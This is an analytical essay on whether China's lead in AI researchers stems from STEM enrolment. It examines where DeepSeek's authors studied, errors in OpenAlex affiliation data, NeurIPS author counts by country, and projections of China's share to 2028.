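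Commentators often say that DeepSeek's team studied only in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, for example, opens by crediting the company's model to "a team entirely educated in China". Later it describes the founders and core technical teams of DeepSeek and Manus, another Chinese-founded company, as only "largely domestically trained". The stronger claim may come from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said that nobody on the team for V2, an earlier model, had returned from overseas.

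The claim is wrong for DeepSeek as a whole. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* looked for authors' degrees on their professional profiles and personal sites, and found two authors of another DeepSeek paper with foreign doctorates, one from Monash University in Australia and one from the University of Texas at Austin.

The Economist makes a narrower claim, that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. The R1 paper lists 18 core contributors. College Towns found degrees for 12 of them, and all were from Chinese universities if Hong Kong counts as China (one person had a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology). The Economist may have traced the other six, but it doesn't list its results by name.

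| Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the first five papers, where known | Ever at a Chinese institution | 197 of 201 |
| Authors of all seven papers, where known | Only ever at Chinese institutions | 145 of 271 |
| Core team, named on all seven papers | Only ever at Chinese institutions | 10 of 31 |
| R1 core contributors, where known | All known degrees from mainland China or Hong Kong | 12 of 12 |

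A writer can therefore describe DeepSeek's staff as 98, 54, 32 or 100 per cent Chinese-trained, depending on the group and the measure. Degrees are a better measure of education than affiliations, because a Chinese-educated researcher who spends a summer at an American laboratory has an American affiliation but still received most of their training in China.

College Towns identified the first degrees of nine of the 12 people from DeepSeek. Eight of those degrees came from universities on the government's Double First-Class list, which covers about one institution in 20. The ninth person started at the little-known Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering, then took a master's degree and a doctorate at Wuhan University. Four of the 12 had postgraduate degrees from Peking University.

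A Chinese degree can involve foreign training. One core contributor earned a doctorate through a joint programme between China's Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing. But most of the China-based academics and researchers whom College Towns identified as advisers to DeepSeek's staff had studied only in China, which suggests that Chinese universities were already training capable supervisors by the 2000s.

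### Why the two methods disagree

The two methods give different results even for the same people. Zegart and Johnston mention foreign affiliations for at least seven of R1's 18 core contributors. College Towns found degrees for six of those seven, and all the degrees were from mainland China or Hong Kong.

Research visits explain some of these cases. One R1 contributor, for example, was a doctoral student at Tsinghua who had also been a visiting student at Stanford. But some of the foreign affiliations probably belong to other people with the same name.

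OpenAlex has probably combined the papers of Zhenda Xie, a member of the core team, with those of an optics researcher, for example. Zegart and Johnston credit Xie with eight years at Optica, a professional society for optics, and the University of California, Los Angeles. According to College Towns, Xie has a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate from Tsinghua.

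OpenAlex users have found similar mistakes. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported a record that mixed the work of a metals researcher with that of at least one biomedical scientist. Other users replied with more examples. Their complaints don't show how common the errors are, but Chinese names in Latin letters should be especially prone to them.

The 2025 study shows other signs of the problem. It places 30 of the 201 authors outside China at the time, including one in Panama and one at a children's hospital in Boston. Some of the 30 may have been outside collaborators or former employees, but if all were working for DeepSeek in China, 15 per cent of the current affiliations would be wrong.

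The 49 authors with American affiliations were linked to 65 institutions in 26 states, including the drug company Pfizer and a fuel cell maker. Zegart and Johnston take this spread as evidence of broad contact with American research, but mistaken links would produce the same spread.

The changes in the core team's figures are hard to explain by people moving. Anyone named on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so a team that still has 31 members should be the same 31 people. Yet the number who had only been at Chinese institutions fell from 14 to 10 in about a year, while all 31 were still contributing to DeepSeek's papers. The update also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, although the 2025 study reported 501. The most likely causes are changes in the database or in how the researchers matched names.

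Mistaken matches make DeepSeek's authors look more international than they are. In the update, 126 of the 271 authors had a foreign affiliation. If a quarter of those affiliations were false, the share who had only been at Chinese institutions would rise from 53.5 to 65 per cent. The data also miss some time spent abroad, because someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing anything would leave no trace in OpenAlex. But the comparison with College Towns suggests that false foreign affiliations are the larger problem.

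The same errors could exaggerate how accomplished the authors with American ties are, because a record that combines two people includes the papers, citations and institutions of both. People with American experience may still be the most cited, but the size of their lead is uncertain. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that citations have also risen because so many researchers cite DeepSeek's own papers.

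### From one company to a country

DeepSeek's staff show that a team educated mostly in China can build a leading AI model, but not how often Chinese universities produce people of that standard. Even with the annotators and compliance staff included, the 356 authors equal less than 1 per cent of the 51,000 active AI researchers whom Digital Science counts in China.

DeepSeek's hiring also affects who is on the list. Liang has said the company might be able to train top talent itself, and it regularly recruits at Peking and Zhejiang universities. A company that recruited Chinese returnees at American conferences would have a different staff.

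But R1's core team may not be unusual. The Economist's figures imply that about 84 per cent of the NeurIPS authors who had a Chinese first degree and worked in China had also done their graduate study there. If DeepSeek had picked 12 people at random from that group, the chance that all of them had stayed in China for graduate study would be 0.84 to the 12th power, or about 12 per cent. A team educated entirely in China is therefore only weak evidence that DeepSeek hires differently from other Chinese employers.

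There don't seem to be similar studies of Moonshot AI or the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of the published information is about founders and senior staff, whose backgrounds vary. Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google and Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Yang turned down other opportunities in America to start a company in China.

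A founder's degree is a poor guide to where the staff studied. Liang earned his degrees in China, but DeepSeek has hired people with doctorates from Texas and Melbourne. Similarly, Yang's American doctorate doesn't mean that Moonshot's engineers trained in the US.

### Chinese-educated staff at American companies

American companies employ many people who studied in China, but the share varies widely between the two teams with published figures. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. By comparison, about 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China.

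Part of the gap comes from who is counted. OpenAI's contributors include marketing, design and leadership staff. If, for example, 150 of the 483 were in such jobs and none of them had studied in China, the share among the technical staff would be 22 per cent. The NeurIPS figure includes doctoral students, many of them from China.

*OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) cites figures from the data company Harmonic showing that the universities that supply the most staff to OpenAI are all American, led by Stanford and the University of California. This is compatible with The Economist's result, because a person with a first degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford can count towards both. The ranking also seems to treat the University of California's campuses as one university, which raises its rank.

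The figure for Meta is higher but much less reliable. In July 2025 a user on X posted a list of 44 people said to work in Meta's new superintelligence team. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* quotes the post, which described half of them as "from China" and three-quarters as first-generation immigrants. The list came from an anonymous employee, as the Indian broadcaster NDTV also reported.

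The post doesn't specify whether "from China" refers to birthplace, citizenship or education. Someone who moved from Shanghai to California at age five might count, although Chinese universities had no part in their training. The team was also unusual because Meta had hired most of it from rivals, with 40 per cent coming from OpenAI. The list is so short that reclassifying five people would move the Chinese share to either 39 or 61 per cent.

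## Testing whether STEM enrolment explains the lead

China's share of graduates in STEM was high long before China led in AI researchers. The BBC's *China opens a new university every week* puts it at 40 per cent in 2013, already more than twice the American share. CSET found it slightly higher in 2020. But China's share of NeurIPS authors, counted by the country of their first degree, rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to between 51 and 57 per cent in 2025. A steady STEM share can't have produced that rise unless something else changed too.

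### When the authors of 2025 were students

Subtracting typical Chinese degree lengths from spring 2025, when researchers submitted their papers, gives a rough date for when each kind of author started university.

| Author in spring 2025 | Started university |
|---|---|
| Second-year doctoral student, straight from a bachelor's degree | 2019 |
| Fifth-year doctoral student who took a three-year master's first | 2013 |
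| Researcher five years past a doctorate | About 2008 |
| Professor aged 45 | About 1998 |

Researchers in the 2019 group went through the same stages six years earlier, and Chinese STEM education grew moderately between the two groups. The American government counted 1.6 million science and engineering graduates in China in 2014, according to the World Economic Forum, and the NCSES data imply 1.98 million at bachelor's level in 2020.

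American degree numbers rose as well, so China's lead in science and engineering first degrees grew by only 5 per cent, from 2.1 to one in 2011 to 2.2 to one in 2020. The ratio of Chinese-educated to American-educated NeurIPS authors tripled, from about 1.45 in 2019 to 4.4 in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in the degree ratio accounts for about 4 per cent of the growth in the author ratio.

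That estimate is probably too low, because some of the older authors in 2019 had studied before Chinese universities expanded. But most NeurIPS authors are young, and even three times as large a contribution would leave nearly all of the change unexplained.

The AI majors began too late to contribute much to the lead. The first 35 programmes admitted students in 2019. Those students graduated in 2023 and could have been second-year doctoral students when they submitted papers in 2025. If each programme had 100 students and one in 20 of them published at NeurIPS that year (both generous guesses), they would have supplied 175 authors, or about 1 per cent of authors with a Chinese first degree. Many would have studied computer science anyway. China's share rose from 29 to 46 per cent, and about three-fifths of that rise had happened by the 2022 conference, before any of these students graduated.

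A steady STEM share can still increase the effect of other changes. Suppose a country has a million graduates a year, and the fraction of its STEM graduates going into AI rises from 2 to 6 per cent. If 20 per cent of graduates are in STEM, the country gains 8,000 extra AI entrants a year. If 40 per cent are, it gains 16,000. The higher share doubles the gain, though it doesn't cause the rise or determine when it starts.

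Doctoral places fit the timing of China's lead better than undergraduate enrolment does. The American Institute of Physics reported that China's growth in doctorates slowed after 2010 because the government limited admissions to protect quality. The number of people starting doctorates rose by about 63 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so those limits have clearly loosened since. China's large number of STEM graduates presumably made it easier to fill the new places with able students.

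### Countries with similar STEM shares

CSET found that Russia, Germany, Iran and India also had STEM shares above 30 per cent. The World Economic Forum puts South Korea above 30 per cent too. If the STEM share strongly influenced how many AI researchers a country produces, these countries should produce many for their size.

To test this explanation, the table uses chart data from The Economist on the countries where NeurIPS 2025 lead authors worked, with about one author per accepted paper. The last column divides by population.

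| Country | STEM share of graduates | Lead authors | Lead authors per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 1,810 | 5.3 |
| South Korea | Over 30% | 244 | 4.7 |
| Germany | Over 30% | 210 | 2.5 |
| China | Over 40% | 2,152 | 1.5 |
| Russia | Over 30% | 10 | 0.07 |
| Iran | Over 30% | 6 | 0.07 |
| India | Over 30% | 28 | 0.02 |

The country with the lowest STEM share has the highest rate, and South Korea's rate is more than 200 times India's. Seven countries are too few for a proper statistical test, and counting researchers by where they work raises the rates of countries that recruit from abroad. But with differences this large, the STEM share is unlikely to be the main cause.

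(The lead-author count also settles a doubt about China's lead by workplace. Long author lists can't inflate a count with one author per paper, and China is still ahead by 1.2 to one.)

India trains strong researchers, but most of them leave. IndiaAI, an Indian government site, reports that 12 per cent of a very select group in MacroPolo's first study had taken their first degrees in India, second only to the United States, and that none of them worked in India. By 2022, about a fifth of India's top researchers were staying, according to MacroPolo. Emigration is only part of India's problem, because the share of researchers with first degrees from India also fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025 in the Carnegie Endowment study.

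Many of India's STEM graduates go into AI, mostly as engineers. The think tank interface analysed a database of 616 million workers' profiles and found that the United States and India supply more AI professionals than any other countries. India lacks the leading research universities and doctoral places to train more of these graduates as researchers.

MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* names KAIST, a South Korean university, as a main reason the country has trained and kept an entirely domestic pool of researchers. South Korea also keeps a larger share of its top researchers than China does.

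Singapore's position in AI research changed too quickly for enrolment to be the reason. MacroPolo reported that Singapore had lost 65 per cent of its top AI talent since 2019. Three years later, its two main universities had climbed from 25th and 29th in the world to 13th and 16th. Three years is too short to train a generation of researchers but long enough for universities to hire them. The early figures come from small samples, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

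Russia and Iran are harder to judge. MacroPolo attributes Russia's supply of top researchers largely to one university, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and found that Iran and Israel trained most of the top researchers from the Middle East. Few lead authors work in either Russia or Iran, so many of the researchers these two countries trained must be abroad. War and sanctions are obvious reasons to leave, and they are unrelated to engineering enrolment.

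### Population, jobs, funding and rewards for publishing

Population explains the size of China's lead in 2025 well. China had about 4.5 times as many people aged 20 to 34 as the United States in 2020, and 4.4 times as many NeurIPS authors in 2025, counted by where they earned their first degree. A young person in China was therefore about as likely as a young American to become an author. In 2019, when China had 1.45 times as many authors, a young person there was only a third as likely as a young American to become one.

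China caught up in AI researchers per person, and because its population is larger, equal rates gave it a large lead in total. Population can't explain the catching up, because the population ratio barely changed in those six years. A large population isn't enough for a lead either, since India has no such lead despite its population.

China's domestic AI industry is a more likely explanation for its lead. Damien Ma told The News International that China had built a "formidable" industry through companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jobs clearly help explain why graduates stay. They may also persuade more students to try a research career, but there is less evidence for that, and China's share of first degrees rose fastest before ChatGPT set off the global AI boom.

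American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to AllMind's digest of Stanford's figures. The comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state and large companies spend, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, if investment alone attracted people into AI research, the United States should be pulling ahead.

Public research funding fits both the timing and the country comparison. AIP traces the growth in Chinese doctorates to about 20 years of heavy government investment in universities. South Korea and Singapore, which have gained ground, also have well-funded research universities. But the effects of funding and STEM enrolment are hard to separate in China because the same government planned both.

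Rewards for publishing could explain some of the catching up even if education had not improved. China Science Daily's *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (2026) describes a "slow research" appeal to university teachers not to judge postgraduate applicants by how many papers they had. If undergraduates need papers to get a postgraduate place, more of them will appear on author lists.

IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, provided a partial test in 2026 of how much conference ratings influence Chinese submissions. The China Computer Federation had moved it from its A list to its B list, and Chinese universities use these lists in promotions. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, which concludes that people may overestimate the ratings' influence. This conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because the article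 gives no figure for the previous year and many authors may have started their papers before the change.

The acceptance rates suggest that China led because its researchers submitted far more papers. IJCAI accepted 541 of the Chinese papers, or 13.3 per cent. The site's breakdown by subject implies that IJCAI accepted about 990 papers in all, so China had about 55 per cent of them, slightly less than its share of submissions. Pressure to publish would produce many submissions and a somewhat below-average acceptance rate, but so would a large number of inexperienced students.

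None of these explanations rules out a role for STEM education, because doctoral places, jobs and funding can only produce researchers if enough people know the mathematics needed to take them up. In 2019 China already had enough of those people but too few doctoral places and careers for them.

### What a large pool is worth

The Economist argues that a large pool of researchers raises the odds of a breakthrough and helps new technology to spread. The first claim follows from probability. If each researcher had a one in 100,000 chance of a major breakthrough in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 40 per cent among China's 51,000 active researchers and 13 per cent among America's 14,000.

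Like Brown and Ma, Brookings argues that a small top fraction of so many graduates is still a large group. An older calculation by the consultancy Accenture, cited in NCEE (2012), found that if only a fifth of Chinese STEM graduates met a world standard, there would still be more than 700,000 of them in 2015, compared with 460,000 graduates in the United States. The one-fifth share was an assumption, and few people in either group would go on to do research.

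Kaiming He's career, which 凤凰网 recounts, shows what one person from a large pool of students can do. A prize in the national physics olympiad got him into Tsinghua. He then took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks, a way to train much deeper neural networks. By Nature's count, that paper is the most cited research paper of this century. He is now at MIT and Google DeepMind.

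His career also weakens the argument that scale matters. A handful of people employed by an American company wrote the paper, and people around the world use its method. A country with fewer researchers can read the same papers and often hire their authors.

A larger talent pool also does little to raise the level of its best people. If ability follows a bell curve, doubling a pool from 10,000 to 20,000 people doubles the number above any given standard, but raises the expected level of the best person by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Doubling helps a lot if a field needs many good researchers, but only a little if a few exceptional people with enough computing power make most of the progress. Seven DeepSeek papers name 356 authors in total, which suggests that a leading model needs hundreds of people, not tens of thousands.

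The argument about spreading technology depends more directly on STEM enrolment, because it also concerns the millions of graduates who never do research. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in components for Nvidia's AI chips. Chinese technicians spent nearly ten years learning to refine it to extreme purity, and China is now the only source. Hardly any of those technicians would appear in a study of AI researchers.

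USCC's *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023), from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that China's wider workforce may lack the technical skill to adapt and deploy what its best scientists invent. The weak test results of ordinary computing students support that concern, but the dysprosium case is evidence against it. Scale probably helps most in work where progress comes from many competent people making improvements over years.

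### Two to one by 2028?

The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), another version of its March article, projects that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. In its figures for 2025, China had 37 per cent of top researchers and America had 32 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2 to one.

Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives China an even larger lead. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent and the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's report of the Carnegie figures. If both shares changed by the same amounts over the next three years, they would reach 54 and 22 per cent in 2028, a ratio of about 2.5.

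Splitting China's share into two factors, production (first degrees) and retention (graduates who work in China), shows what that would require. The scenarios below assume that Chinese-educated researchers abroad, and everyone educated elsewhere, choose between countries as they did in 2025. A factor that "keeps rising" rises again by as much as it did from 2022 to 2025.

| Scenario for 2028 | Production | Retention | Working in China | Working in the US | Ratio |
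|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2025 | 57% | 69% | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| Only production keeps rising | 68% | 69% | 48% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Only retention keeps rising | 57% | 81% | 47% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Both keep rising | 68% | 81% | 56% | 25% | 2.2 |

To reach a ratio of two to one, China would need to repeat about 85 per cent of its recent gains in both production and retention. But the gains have been shrinking. Production rose by 17 points between the 2019 and 2022 conferences and by 11 in the next three years. Over the same periods, retention rose by 20 to 25 points, depending on the study, and then by 10 to 12. If each rises by another seven points, the ratio in 2028 will be about 1.7 to one. Two to one is possible, but a somewhat lower ratio seems more likely.

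Falling births won't affect the result, because nearly everyone who will publish in 2028 has already started a degree. The Lowy Institute contrasts annual births of 8 or 9 million with university enrolments above 10 million, but those babies won't reach university until the 2040s. The unusually large class that began Chinese doctorates in 2025 will be in its third year by 2028, which could keep production rising faster than the slowing trend suggests.

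American policy could raise the ratio too. Tighter visa rules and fewer doctoral places would keep more Chinese graduates in China, though most researchers already in the United States will probably stay. The American share could also fall without anyone leaving if more American researchers join companies that don't publish.

The sanctions dispute may distort the measure before 2028, because the science association CAST said it would redirect its NeurIPS 2026 funding to other conferences, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash*. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, would be a useful check. Chinese papers dominated ICML in July 2026, with Tsinghua and Peking universities in the lead, according to 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026).

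### Researchers and leading models

The number of NeurIPS authors working in China overtook the number working in the United States some time between 2022 and 2025, but as of December 2026 the strongest public models still come from American companies. Carnegie describes a regular pattern in which an American laboratory releases a frontier model and a Chinese model with downloadable weights follows close behind.

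The gap is small by some measures. AllMind's digest gives a difference of 39 points in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This is a limited test, because a model can score well in short conversations but do worse at long technical tasks.

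China's many researchers may be the reason it stays so close to the United States in AI with less private investment and restricted access to the best chips. But it is also easier to follow than to lead, because a follower knows which approaches worked and can study the leader's products. Both explanations fit the narrowing gap, so the gap can't show how much the number of researchers contributed.

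The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026) argues that people are harder to develop, stockpile or replace than the other things technology depends on. This has become less true of AI research. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research, so a country can replace some researchers with computing power.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems do as much research as 10,000 people in China and 100,000 in the United States, because American companies have more chips. Adding these to Digital Science's headcounts would give China the equivalent of 61,000 researchers and the United States 114,000. The United States would then have 1.9 times China's research capacity, even though China has 3.6 times as many human researchers.

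If AI systems need experts to choose problems and check results, the supply of human researchers may continue to limit progress. Each expert would then become more valuable, and a country with many experts would gain more from every new chip. People still do much of this choosing and checking, but a small number can direct a great deal of AI work. This makes the best few thousand researchers more important than the next fifty thousand, so raising the share of students in STEM is a slow and uncertain way for a country to improve its position in frontier AI research.
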